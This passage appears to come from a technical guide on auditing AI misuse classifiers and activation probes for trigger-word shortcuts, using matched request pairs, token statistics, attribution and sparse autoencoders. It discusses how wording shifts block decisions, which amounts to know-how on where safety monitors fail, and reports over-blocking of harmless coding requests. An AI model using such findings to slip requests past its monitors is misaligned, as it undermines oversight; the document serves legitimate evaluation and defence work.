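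Translating the Rust code into C removes the `unsafe` keyword but keeps the manual memory handling. The C version also has fewer protections, because C lacks Rust's ownership rules, which prevent a large class of programming errors, according to Red Hat Research Quarterly. If the classifier blocks the Rust version of a request but allows the C version, unchecked memory access alone can't explain the difference.

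However, the classifier may associate C with exploits if its training data contained many written in C. Translation could then raise the score and hide the effect of losing the keyword. The tester can estimate the effect of switching to C by translating Rust functions that never used `unsafe`. Suppose translation raises the block rate by 5 points for those functions and lowers it by 8 points for functions with the keyword. The keyword and any other differences between the two groups then account for about 13 points.

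Adding a comment doesn't change what a program does, so a tester can add "this version avoids unsafe code" to a safe function and compare it with the same function commented "this version avoids unchecked code". The comparison is clean because both comments are true, harmless and about equally long. But it tests the word only in an English sentence, and a classifier might treat the keyword in running code differently. For some Rust files, a better test is to add the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, which tells the compiler to reject any unsafe block. If adding it raises the classifier's misuse score, the classifier is treating a safety restriction as a sign of misuse.

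These edits are most useful together because they have different side effects. A classifier that responds to low-level memory work would block the original and the C translation but allow the safe function and the version with the comment. One that relies on the word would block the original and the version with the comment but allow the C translation. A mixed result would suggest that both the memory work and the word matter, or that the word matters only near pointers.

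### Working through a result

Suppose, with invented figures, that a tester submits 200 matched pairs of harmless requests and gets these decisions:

| | Blocked without the word | Allowed without the word |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocked with the word** | 10 | 34 |
| **Allowed with the word** | 4 | 152 |

The block rates come from adding up each version's blocks:

- with the word: (34 + 10) / 200 = 22%
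- without the word: (4 + 10) / 200 = 7%

Since the policy allows all these requests, both figures are false positive rates on this set. The word raises the rate by 15 percentage points. In the 10 pairs where the classifier blocked both versions, something else caused the blocks, so removing the word would not help those users.

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the two decisions differ:

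flip rate = (34 + 4) / 200 = 19%

The flip rate is higher than 15% because it counts changes in both directions. It measures how often an edit that should not matter changes the decision, but it does not by itself show that the word makes blocks more likely. If 19 pairs had flipped one way and 19 the other, the flip rate would still be 19%, but the two block rates would be equal.

McNemar's test checks whether the flips lean in one direction by more than chance would explain. It ignores the 162 pairs with matching decisions, because they carry no information about direction. If the word had no effect, each of the 38 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 19 would go each way. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

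(34 − 4)² / (34 + 4) = 900 / 38 ≈ 23.7

If there were no real effect, this number would average about 1 and exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. It would reach 23.7 by chance about once in a million tests. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) uses an exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probability directly and works better when there are few flips. The paper compared prompts with and without an opening claim of legal authority, and found significantly more refusals with the claim in three models and three languages.

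The statistic measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. If the same 34 and 4 flips had come from 2,000 pairs, the statistic would still be 23.7, but the word would have raised the block rate by only 1.5 points. A useful report therefore gives both block rates and a confidence interval for the difference between them, which here is about 9 to 21 points.

The 4 reversed flips may have happened because the replacement text raised the score, or because the system gives different answers to identical input. Submitting some unchanged requests twice would show how often the answers differ. Each request should start in a new conversation with stored memory turned off, so that earlier text can't affect the decision.

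McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Two hundred pairs built from ten source files could contain only ten independent results, since one odd file might flip all twenty of its pairs. HateCheck generated most of its cases from 460 templates, so a fault in one template can show up several times. XSTest uses only handwritten prompts, with deliberately varied wording.

Testing many words also raises the chance of a false alarm. A tester who tries 20 harmless words and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each should expect about one. The legal study used Holm's correction, which applies the strictest standard to the strongest result and relaxes it step by step for the others. With 20 words, the strongest result would count only if chance would produce a result at least that strong no more than 0.25% of the time.

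All these figures depend on which requests are tested, because a small rise in score flips the decision only for requests near the threshold. Zhang and colleagues addressed this in one experiment by using prompts that the models refused about half the time. This makes a small effect easier to detect, but the resulting rates apply only to borderline requests. To estimate how many users a word affects, the tester needs a random sample of real requests that contain it.

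### Who decides that a request is harmless

A flip is an error only if both versions should get the same decision, so someone has to label them. Five trained annotators judged each HateCheck case, and their agreement was almost perfect (0.93 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Röttger and colleagues still removed 22 cases on which fewer than four annotators gave the intended label, along with 151 others from the same templates.

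Cybersecurity requests will probably produce more disagreement, as they did in CyberDualEval's expert ratings. Linder and colleagues had experts sort example prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious, then look for prompts in the same category that a reasonable policy could treat differently. The same search would improve a contrast set by finding distinctions that the labels don't capture. A trigger-word test can avoid most of these disputes by using only clearly benign requests.

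The labellers should have the written policy in force on the test date and judge the two versions separately, without knowing the classifier's decisions. If they see the versions side by side, they may assume both deserve the same label. Dropping pairs whose two versions received different labels removes edits that changed more than the word.

Language models can label more cheaply, but they may disagree with one another. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) used five models to judge whether prompts asked for working code or for knowledge. They split three to two on a request about hiding what a program does. On a request for a video game that rewards violence, one model refused to give a label and the other four split evenly. A model that itself associates security vocabulary with harm could also label harmless requests as harmful, which would make the classifier's mistakes look correct.

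### When the edit changes too much

Replacing a word can change what the user wants. "Explain this exploit" and "explain this bug" are different requests, and a policy could allow one more readily than the other. Inserting an unrelated word can also change the request. Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that one model almost never refused and appended words it was especially sensitive to, mostly sexual and violent terms. The refusal rate was 37 points higher than with neutral words of similar length. But in 98.6% of its refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. It may have misread the prompt, or the unexplained word may have been a reasonable cause for concern.

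Edits can also leave traces unrelated to the suspected word. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original film reviews from edited ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the people editing the reviews had been told to change as little as possible. If every request without the word is an edited one, a classifier may react to clumsy editing, and the tester will attribute the effect to the word. To avoid this, the tester can remove the word from half of the original requests and add it to the other half, so that versions with and without the word are edited equally often.

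Model-written edits tend to leave stronger traces because a model reuses the same patterns. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes generated pairs with similar topics and wording that differ only in intent. That is the right aim, but each benign version takes the perspective of a defender or scholar, names four to six real laws, cases or organisations, and ends by stating that the answer must not give operational detail. A classifier could do very well on these pairs by looking for the closing statement, but it would then wrongly flag a programmer who simply asks for help with a crash.

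The harmful half of a dataset can have the opposite fault. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) describes how CySecBench, a public set of 12,662 cybersecurity prompts, was built: one model listed 657 malicious terms and another wrote prompts around them. This method produces many harmful requests with alarming words and almost none without them. According to the review, CySecBench's builders also reported no measure of agreement between labellers.

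People should therefore read a sample of any generated set. They can also mask the suspected word and check whether a simple classifier can still identify the edited version in each pair. If it can, the pairs differ in more than that word.

### What outsiders can test

Most outsiders can test only the harmless requests in a contrast set, because testing the harmful ones means writing realistic requests for help with attacks and submitting them to a company that monitors for them. Anthropic runs a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible ways around Fable 5's safeguards. Outsiders can use it to report a missed attack, but it does not supply a set of labelled harmful requests for measuring how often attacks get through.

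The harmless column is enough to show that a word causes false positives. Anthropic's API returns a stop signal when the system blocks a request, so testers don't have to guess from the wording of the reply. XSTest had that difficulty with chatbots when its automatic search for refusal phrases counted GPT-4's condolences on a dead hamster as a refusal.

But tests that use only harmless requests can't measure how many attacks the classifier catches. An outsider who uses them to find that `unsafe` causes false positives can't tell how many more attacks the classifier would miss if the developer reduced the word's influence.

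Developers can answer that question because they have harmful examples and can see the scores. They can use the scores to measure a word's average effect even when neither version of a pair crosses the threshold, and this takes far fewer pairs than counting flips. Researchers can do the same with guard models they download and run themselves. When a pair in the harmful column flips, the classifier has missed the attack in one of the two versions. A developer has good reason to publish only the rate of such misses, since the pairs would show attackers which wording to use.

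## Finding shortcuts nobody has guessed

Matched pairs can test only cues that somebody already suspects, such as `unsafe`. A search for unsuspected cues, such as "for" and "there" in SNLI, has to start from the training data, the classifier's decisions or its internal calculations, depending on what the searcher can access. The candidates it finds then need separate tests.

The best evidence on searching for unguessed shortcuts comes from vulnerability detectors, which are models that read source code and decide whether it contains a security flaw. Misuse classifiers instead judge what a user wants, but both kinds of model read code, and researchers can download many of the detectors along with their training data. Shortcuts are common in this field. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences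 and found spurious correlations in 20% of them. *Chasing Shadows* judged them "likely present" in more than 20% of newer papers on language models and security, though without explicit evidence.

### Counting tokens in the training data

The simplest search takes the labelled training set and ranks every token by how strongly it goes with one label. A common score is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

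PMI(token, label) = log₂( P(label | token) / P(label) )

A PMI of 0 means the token's presence doesn't change the probability of the label. A PMI of 1 means the label is twice as likely when the token is present, and −1 means half as likely.

Arp and colleagues published counts that show how this works. Of their 39,757 code snippets, 26.3% were labelled vulnerable. While reading a random sample by hand, they noticed that certain buffer sizes (the amount of memory a program reserves for a piece of text) seemed to occur under only one label, so they counted them. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts, assuming each occurrence comes from a different snippet. The z-statistic is the one Gardner and colleagues used for SNLI.

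| Buffer size | Occurrences | Labelled vulnerable | PMI with "vulnerable" | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,364 | 2,049 (32.2%) | 0.29 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 70 | 17 (24.3%) | −0.11 | −0.4 |
| 128 | 26 | 2 (7.7%) | −1.77 | −2.2 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 4 (4.0%) | −2.72 | −5.1 |
| 32 | 116 | 1 (0.9%) | −4.93 | −6.2 |

A size of 32 almost guarantees the label "safe", although nothing about that number makes code safe. A developer needs both the PMI and z-statistic rankings because they put different numbers first. PMI ranks 32 first because its link to the label is so strong. The z-statistic ranks 100 first because thousands of occurrences leave little doubt that a link exists, even a weak one.

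PMI overstates how strongly rare tokens are associated with a label. A token that occurs once, in a vulnerable snippet, scores 1.93, compared with 0.29 for a buffer size of 100. The usual remedy is to add imaginary occurrences of every token, split between the labels in the same proportions as the whole dataset. Adding 100 per token lowers the one-off token's score to 0.04 and leaves the score for the buffer size of 100 at 0.29.

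PMI also has a maximum, which is 1 in the invented `unsafe` data because half the requests were harmful. `unsafe` would score 0.91 because 94% of the requests containing it were harmful, and a token at 99% would score 0.99. Log-odds, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from that example, separates the two tokens better, with scores of 3.9 and 6.6.

None of these scores shows that a model uses the token. Arp and colleagues then trained VulDeePecker, a neural vulnerability detector, on the same snippets. Its preprocessing replaces numbers with placeholders such as "INT1", so it could not distinguish a buffer size of 32 from one of 100, however well those sizes predicted the label. The ranking also misses cues that aren't single tokens, such as length or sentence structure, and it will put "ransomware" near the top for any misuse dataset because the word is relevant to misuse.

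### Training on part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a classifier that is given only part of each example, which should not be enough to answer correctly. Gururangan and colleagues built one that was not given the captions. Unlike a token ranking, a partial-input baseline can pick up combinations of cues that nobody has listed.

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) reports results for a simple classifier given only the word counts for each function, with no information about order or structure. The last column below gives the score for flagging every function, calculated from each dataset's share of vulnerable functions.

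| Dataset | F1, word counts only | F1, best published detector | F1, flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

The BigVul result is striking, particularly since training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. F1 is not very informative for Devign, because flagging everything scores slightly higher. Accuracy is more useful there, and on that measure word counts reached 63%, the best detector reached 68%, and always answering "safe" would score about 52%.

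The same paper gives a reason to doubt that the published detectors find vulnerabilities at all. Two researchers checked 300 functions labelled vulnerable and confirmed 151. For all 151, they needed information from outside the function, such as what another function returns. The paper calls spurious correlations "the only plausible explanation" for the detectors' good scores, but acknowledges elsewhere that it did not prove this. The weaker statement seems right to us, because a function can contain real evidence of a flaw without proving it, such as a copy operation with no length check beside it, and word counts could pick up some of that evidence.

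Other partial inputs reveal other leaks:

- **Comments only.** Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, had to clean VulDeePecker's dataset because some vulnerable functions had a comment containing the word "bad" above them. A classifier trained on comments would have found this at once. The leak isn't universal, since *Explaining the Contributing Factors for Vulnerability Detection in Machine Learning* (2024) found that removing comments and symbols from Java projects made no difference.
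- **Length only.** Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, paired vulnerable functions with their repaired versions. Calling the shorter one vulnerable was right about 90% of the time, because repairs usually add code.
- **One number.** Arp and colleagues examined a neural system that detects attacks on a network of household devices. It caught 88.2% of the malicious traffic at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A rule that looked only at the number of packets in each ten-second window caught 99.6%.

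For a misuse classifier around a coding agent, the natural parts to test separately are the user's message, comments, identifiers (the names programmers choose) and tool output. If identifiers alone predict the labels nearly as well as the full text, the developer should check which identifiers are the most predictive. A poor score is evidence against shortcuts only in the part of the input that the baseline was given.

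A simple classifier's good score doesn't show that the full model relies on the same shortcut, but it can make that likely. Arp and colleagues found that a linear classifier using runs of three tokens caught 96.3% of vulnerable snippets at a false positive rate of 2.9%, while VulDeePecker caught 81.8%. They suspect that VulDeePecker's network merely combines telltale tokens and ignores their order over longer stretches. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) found that a classifier given only standard code metrics, which are simple measurements of a program's size and complexity, performed as well as leading language models. When they changed the metrics in the code, the language models' predictions tended to shift by a corresponding amount, which is evidence that the models themselves use this shortcut, not just that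 the data allows it.

### Editing the input

A tester who can only submit requests to the classifier can still look for shortcuts by editing those requests. The tester starts with a harmless request that the classifier blocks, deletes or replaces one token at a time, and lists the tokens whose deletion or replacement lifts the block.

Deleting tokens one at a time takes one query per token, so for a long coding session it is better to start with whole files or functions and then narrow down. Redundancy is a larger problem. If "exploit" and "payload" would each be enough to cause the block, deleting only one of them doesn't lift it, so neither appears to matter. Deleting them together would reveal the effect, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens.

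Removing a whole category of text is a good way to find cues that nobody would list. Arp and colleagues did this with two systems that identify a program's author, using programming contest entries. Contestants tend to paste in a personal template, much of which the program never runs. When the researchers removed the unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. When they retrained the systems without it, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original level, which shows that the systems had relied heavily on the templates even though other evidence was available.

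Risse and Böhme applied the idea to six vulnerability detectors, all of them language models and five of them from a public leaderboard. They made eleven kinds of edit that do not affect whether a function is vulnerable, and measured the drop in accuracy on the Devign data. Some of the results:

| Edit | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add white space | Below 1 on average |
| Rename the function or its parameters | About 1 or less |
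| Remove all comments | About 1 or less |
| Reorder the function's parameters | 2.3 to 10.6 |
| Paste code from the training set in as a comment | 2.1 to 11.5 |
| Add an extra function and call it | 1.8 to 18.1 |

A tester worried about alarming names would have tried renaming first and found almost nothing. Newer models may behave differently. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey, cites work in which changing variable names and surface syntax greatly changed a language model's judgment. According to the survey, tokens such as `malloc` and `memcpy`, two routine memory functions in C, can also lead a model to report flaws in safe code.

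These accuracy figures probably understate how often the edits changed a decision. If an edit corrects some wrong answers and makes an equal number of right answers wrong, accuracy stays the same even though many decisions have flipped. The flip rate, the share of decisions that change after an edit, would have been a better measure here.

Fixing a classifier's reliance on one cue also gives little evidence about its reliance on others. Retraining on edited code recovered about two thirds of the loss when the test used the same kind of edit, but when the test used a different kind, the loss was larger than before retraining.

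### Edits that should change the answer

Risse and Böhme also tested the six detectors on vulnerable functions alongside their repaired versions. Average accuracy fell from 65.7% on the standard test to 43.4%. A detector that gave both versions the same answer would score exactly 50%, so the detectors must have got some pairs backwards. Function length is one possible reason, because a detector that associates longer functions with flaws could flag the repaired version if the repair added code, but nobody has tested this.

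In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained five language models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters to tell vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones. On new data of the same kind, the models reached an F1 between 78% and 84% and wrongly flagged 22% to 30% of the safe functions. They wrongly flagged 94% to 95% of repaired versions of vulnerable functions, which should concern anyone who trains a misuse classifier.

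The models had evidently learned what vulnerable functions tend to look like, and a repaired function looks much the same. A classifier trained on malware requests and unrelated requests about spreadsheets could likewise learn what malware requests tend to look like. Testing with repaired functions shows that a shortcut exists but doesn't identify it, because the repair leaves the subject, the names and the structure unchanged.

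Huang and colleagues also trained versions that write out their reasoning before answering. Edits that preserve a program's meaning lowered the F1 scores of the ordinary versions by between 3.9 and 7.2 points, and those of the reasoning versions by little more than one point in most cases. The reasoning versions also flagged fewer repaired functions, but they missed many more real vulnerabilities.

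Cichoń and Dmitruk found a similar tendency in 68 newer models without training any of them for the task. Of these, 64 gave both versions in a pair the same answer more often than chance would explain. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of pairs and got only 11% of pairs right, yet its F1 of 0.67 was the highest of the seven models tested through an API. A model that flagged everything would get the same F1. These tests present each function without the program around it, so some pairs may be impossible to decide. An agent that can read the whole project and run the code has much more information.

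### Grouping the harmless requests that a classifier blocks

A developer with logs can look for patterns in the classifier's mistakes. The developer collects blocked requests that reviewers have judged harmless, along with harmless requests that passed for comparison, groups similar requests, usually by their embeddings, and looks for words that are more common among the blocked ones.

The groups often correspond to kinds of work. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a paper on systems that look for intruders in company networks, observes that false positives are "rarely random" and come from legitimate work that resembles an attack. Its test data include labelled look-alikes such as incident response, nightly backups and software profiling, so each false positive has a known cause. A test set for a misuse classifier could include labelled examples of debugging,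 memory management and reverse engineering.

Comparing words without comparing groups can mislead badly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has 500 blocked and 10,000 allowed requests, all harmless:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 500 | 10,000 |
| All requests containing `unsafe` | 200 (40%) | 200 (2%) |
| Systems programming requests | 400 | 400 |
| Systems programming requests containing `unsafe` | 200 (50%) | 200 (50%) |

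Overall, `unsafe` is twenty times as common in blocked requests as in allowed ones. Among systems programming requests, it is equally common in both groups, so the keyword doesn't explain which of those requests the classifier blocked. The developer should look for something else that low-level code has in common.

Language models can do much of the sorting. Huang and colleagues had one compare each faulty explanation with a reference explanation and summarise what went wrong. The model then derived a list of error types from a sample of about 3,000 summaries and assigned every error to a type. This works for detectors that write out their reasoning, but a classifier that returns only a score provides no explanation to compare. A language model asked why such a classifier blocked a request would have to guess, and it would probably pick the most alarming word, as a person would. Reviewers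 can at least check whether the flagged text shows the suspected behaviour or merely matches a keyword, a rule taken from *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), a study of scanners for add-ons to AI agents.

### Tracing a decision back to tokens

With access to the model itself, a developer can check which parts of an input produced the score. For a linear classifier, the developer can read this from the weights. Arp and colleagues trained one to detect malicious Android apps, taking the harmless apps from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores. The address "play.google.com" was one of the five strongest signs that an app was harmless. When they took both kinds of app from Google's store, the classifier caught 84.6% of the malware, down from 96.4%.

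A neural network has no such list of weights, so researchers estimate each token's contribution. Gradient attribution calculates how much the score would change if the numbers representing a token changed very slightly. Related methods pass the score backwards through the network and divide it among the tokens at each step. The output is a relevance value for each token in a single input.

Arp and colleagues used a method of the second kind on VulDeePecker and took the ten most relevant tokens in each snippet. The placeholder "INT1" was in the top ten for 70.8% of snippets and an opening bracket for 61.1%. They conclude that the network relies on combinations of artifacts. But brackets are common in code, and the ranking does not adjust for how often each token occurs, so these percentages are weaker evidence than the success of their simple linear classifier. Attribution is easier to judge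 when the location of the right answer is known. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) describes a case in which the prediction rested on lines unrelated to the flaw.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for. They planted shortcuts in image data, for example by adding a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all children below puberty. They then compared networks that had learned the shortcut with networks that had not.

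Attribution maps highlighted the tag when the researchers supplied X-rays that contained it, but the maps for networks that ignored the tag often highlighted it too. An X-ray without the tag cannot show the problem, and someone who has never thought of tags may have no reason to include an X-ray that has one. A shortcut based on a blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

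They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among participants who had not been told about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 3 with each of three kinds of explanation and 4 without an explanation. The explanations made people warier but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among those who had been told, only one explanation method produced a clear rejection, with a median of 2. That method measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, so it cannot find a shortcut that nobody has guessed.

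*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanation methods may work for unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare them. Text may also be easier than images. A developer can run attribution on harmless requests that the classifier blocked, which probably contain whatever caused the blocks, and then average each token's relevance over all its occurrences. This addresses missing examples and common tokens such as brackets, but not false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues also cite research on text in which the best attribution method varied with the task and the shortcut.

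Influence methods trace a decision to training examples. They estimate how the model's error on one input would change if a given training example counted for more or less, then rank the examples by that estimate. If the top examples for a blocked graphics request were all malware requests containing `unsafe`, the keyword would be an obvious candidate, as would anything else they share. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests, images with the planted signal led back to training images that had it. But a person still had to choose such an image and notice what the results had in common, and participants in the user study did not manage this.

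### Probes and sparse features

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes a text. As *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains, researchers first used probes to find out what information activations contain, and later turned them into monitors for misuse. Fable 5's system uses a probe to screen all traffic. Probes can therefore help researchers find shortcuts, but they can also rely on shortcuts themselves.

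Cichoń and Dmitruk found that six of the models they studied were at or close to chance when asked which of two versions of a function was vulnerable, but probes on the same models' activations ranked the pair correctly 81% to 82% of the time. On pairs of nearly equal length, the probes were still right 78% of the time, against 64% for a baseline that weighs individual tokens. But their accuracy fell to about 55% on pairs where the repair had removed code, because they had largely learned to recognise added code. Even a probe without this fault shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

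Probes that screen for harmful requests also rely on lexical shortcuts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports false positive rates of 40% to 80% on XSTest's safe questions.

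Labels supplied by a model can hide a classifier's shortcut if that model relies on the same one. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) used labels from a language model and excluded unlabelled stretches of text from both training and evaluation.

Researchers have begun to examine what probes respond to. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) ranked tokens by how strongly they activated probes for different kinds of harm. Many of the top words were relevant, but the lists also included "say", "top" and "stopped". These could be shortcuts that nobody would guess or just noise, and the ranking alone is not enough to determine which. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced a sentiment probe back to the model's internal features. The most informative feature was almost equally active on positive and negative texts, which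 suggests that it detects the subject area rather than the sentiment.

Sparse autoencoders come closest to finding shortcuts without a prior guess. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. This restriction encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable thing. *Position* (2025), a paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, argues that they are suited to discovering unknown concepts.

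Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) built a tool for exploring text classifiers with sparse autoencoders, described in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. For each feature, it shows snippets of text that activate the feature, how the classifier's predicted probabilities change with it, and a table of right and wrong decisions on the texts where it is active. Their example is a feature for sports statistics in a classifier of news topics. A developer of a misuse classifier could sort features by false positives and read the snippets for the worst ones. This could reveal candidate shortcuts that no ranking of single tokens could produce, such as a feature that is active on manual memory management in any language, with or without `unsafe`.

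It isn't yet clear how often this works. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a standard benchmark for removing spurious signals with sparse autoencoders, in which a probe trained to detect the signal picks out the relevant features. Somebody has to know the signal beforehand, so a good score doesn't show that a developer would have found it by browsing. People also have to name each feature from a few snippets, and a plausible name can be wrong.

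### From candidate to finding

All these searches examine many possibilities and report the most extreme, so some candidates will appear by chance. The remedy is a matched-pair test on requests not used in the search. Arp and colleagues call the use of test data in earlier experiments data snooping, and found it, at least in part, in 73% of the papers they reviewed. The new requests should preferably come from a different source or a later period, because a random split of the old data would reproduce the same artifacts.

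New data also make the statistical correction much cheaper. Suppose a search through 28,000 words, the size of SNLI's vocabulary, produces 50 candidates. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of any false alarm, the required number of flips, all in the same direction, under the exact version of McNemar's test is:

| What the tester tried on the matched pairs | Strictest p-value required | Flips needed |
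|---|---|---|
| One word chosen in advance | 0.05 | 6 |
| 50 candidates from an earlier search | 0.001 | 11 |
| All 28,000 words | 0.0000018 | 21 |

The tester should report how many candidates entered this stage, including those that failed. The tester should also estimate the size of the effect from the new pairs, because a word that tops a long ranking will usually have a smaller effect when measured again.

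It helps to mix randomly chosen ordinary words, about as common as the suspected shortcuts, into the list of candidates. If the test identifies several of these ordinary words as shortcuts, the edits themselves are probably changing the classifier's decisions. A suspected word can also fail the test because it affects decisions only in combination with others. If ten tokens related to memory management each have no effect alone, the tester should replace all ten together before ruling out the group.

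## Telling a shortcut from a cautious threshold or a broad policy

A programmer whose harmless request is blocked usually can't tell why. The classifier may have reacted to a word. The classifier's developer may have set the threshold so low that many harmless requests exceed it, regardless of wording. Or the written policy may cover the request, and the developer intended the block. A reaction to a word calls for retraining, while a broad policy calls for a change in the rules. If the classifier is reacting to the Rust keyword `unsafe`, raising the threshold to release those requests would also let through harmful requests that have nothing to do with Rust.

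These causes can combine, as in the earlier example of a word that adds 0.4 to a debugging request's score. A higher threshold would let that request through, but the word would still add 0.4 to its score.

### Checking the policy

Testers check the policy first, because the tests for a word reaction and a low threshold need requests that the policy allows. Labellers judge the request by the version in force on the day of the block, as they would for a contrast set. If that version restricts the request, the block was correct, even if the classifier was reacting to a word. When Anthropic published its four categories for Fable 5, it described them as its current thinking and asked for criticism. The categories may therefore change, so a tester should keep a dated copy.

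Wrong labels can make a word seem to cause blocks that actually follow from the policy. In July 2026, Anthropic's policy restricted much of the work of finding vulnerabilities. A tester who labelled all such requests "allow" would find a high block rate for requests that contain "vulnerability" and might blame the word. Correct labels would remove most of those requests from the test and leave work such as repairing a known flaw. If the classifier blocks these repair requests more often when the user writes "vulnerability" than when the user describes the same flaw in other words, the tester has a reason to suspect the word.

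The policy doesn't guarantee that any particular request in the low-risk dual-use category will pass, so no single block is clearly a mistake. A tester can still compare block rates. If the classifier blocks 60% of requests with a certain word and 30% of the same requests without it, the word is affecting the classifier's decisions.

### Comparing scores at every threshold

A developer can distinguish a classifier's reaction to a word from a low threshold by comparing scores within matched pairs of requests, one with the word and one without it. The score gap is the first score minus the second. Moving the threshold changes which requests the system blocks but doesn't change the score gaps.

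The developer can also recalculate the block rates at many thresholds. Here are invented results for two classifiers on the same harmless pairs:

| Threshold | Classifier A, with the word | Classifier A, without it | Classifier B, with the word | Classifier B, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90% | 20% | 75% | 74% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 6% | 40% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

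The word has a strong effect on classifier A. Users would hardly notice it at a threshold of 0.8, but they would see the full effect if the developer later chose a more cautious threshold. The word has little effect on classifier B at any threshold, but at 0.4 classifier B still blocks about 40% of harmless requests, so its users may complain as much as classifier A's.

The block rates and the score gap are directly related. If *B*(*t*) is the share of requests that score at least *t*, and scores run from 0 to 1, then

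average score gap = ∫₀¹ [*B*with(*t*) − *B*without(*t*)] d*t*

The average gap equals the difference between the two block rates, averaged over all thresholds. So a word with a nonzero average gap must change the block rate at some thresholds, even if it doesn't at the current one.

Classifier B's results don't yet prove that its threshold is the problem, because it might be reacting to something that both versions of each request share, such as a file format or another word. The developer should also look at the scores of harmful requests. If nearly all of them score above 0.8, a higher threshold would release most of the harmless requests and few harmful ones, so the current threshold is merely cautious. If many harmful requests score around 0.5, no threshold will work well, because the scores don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

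Raw score gaps can mislead near the ends of the scale. A word that multiplies the odds of harm by 15, as in the earlier `unsafe` example, moves a score of 0.1 to 0.63, but a score of 0.01 only to 0.13 and a score of 0.9 only to 0.99. Comparing log-odds avoids this problem because the word adds the same amount to the log-odds in all three cases.

Outsiders can't see the classifier's scores, but they can get part of the answer from how often it blocks the version without the word. In the earlier hypothetical test of 200 pairs, that rate was 7%, which a cautious threshold or another shortcut might explain. The 15-point difference applies only to the threshold in use on the day of the test.

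### Borkan's metrics for a single word

Matched pairs take time to write, and a developer with a large labelled test set may want to check hundreds of words at once. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) proposed five suitable metrics in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. They worked at Jigsaw, which developed Perspective, and wanted to find out whether classifiers gave comments higher toxicity scores for mentioning groups such as gay people or Muslims. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) calculates three of the metrics for single terms, and a developer would do the same to check for trigger words.

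Those three metrics are AUCs. For a different part of the test set, each gives the chance that a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one. In the metrics' names, "subgroup" means requests that contain the word, "background" means all other requests, and "positive" means harmful.

| Metric | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | With the word | With the word | The classifier can't separate harmful from harmless requests that contain the word |
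| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC | Without the word | With the word | Harmless requests with the word score too high, so false positives are likely |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC | With the word | Without the word | Harmful requests with the word score too low, so missed attacks are likely |

The other two metrics, the average equality gaps, compare requests that have the same label:

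average equality gap = ½ − P(a request without the word scores higher than one with it)

The developer calculates one gap for harmless requests and one for harmful requests. A gap of 0 means that requests with the word tend to score neither higher nor lower than requests without it. At 0.5, requests with the word always score higher, and at −0.5 they always score lower.

None of the five metrics depends on the threshold, so a low threshold cannot produce a bad result on any of them. A broad policy can produce one if the developer labels requests that it restricts as "harmless". Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that reliable labels are a significant assumption.

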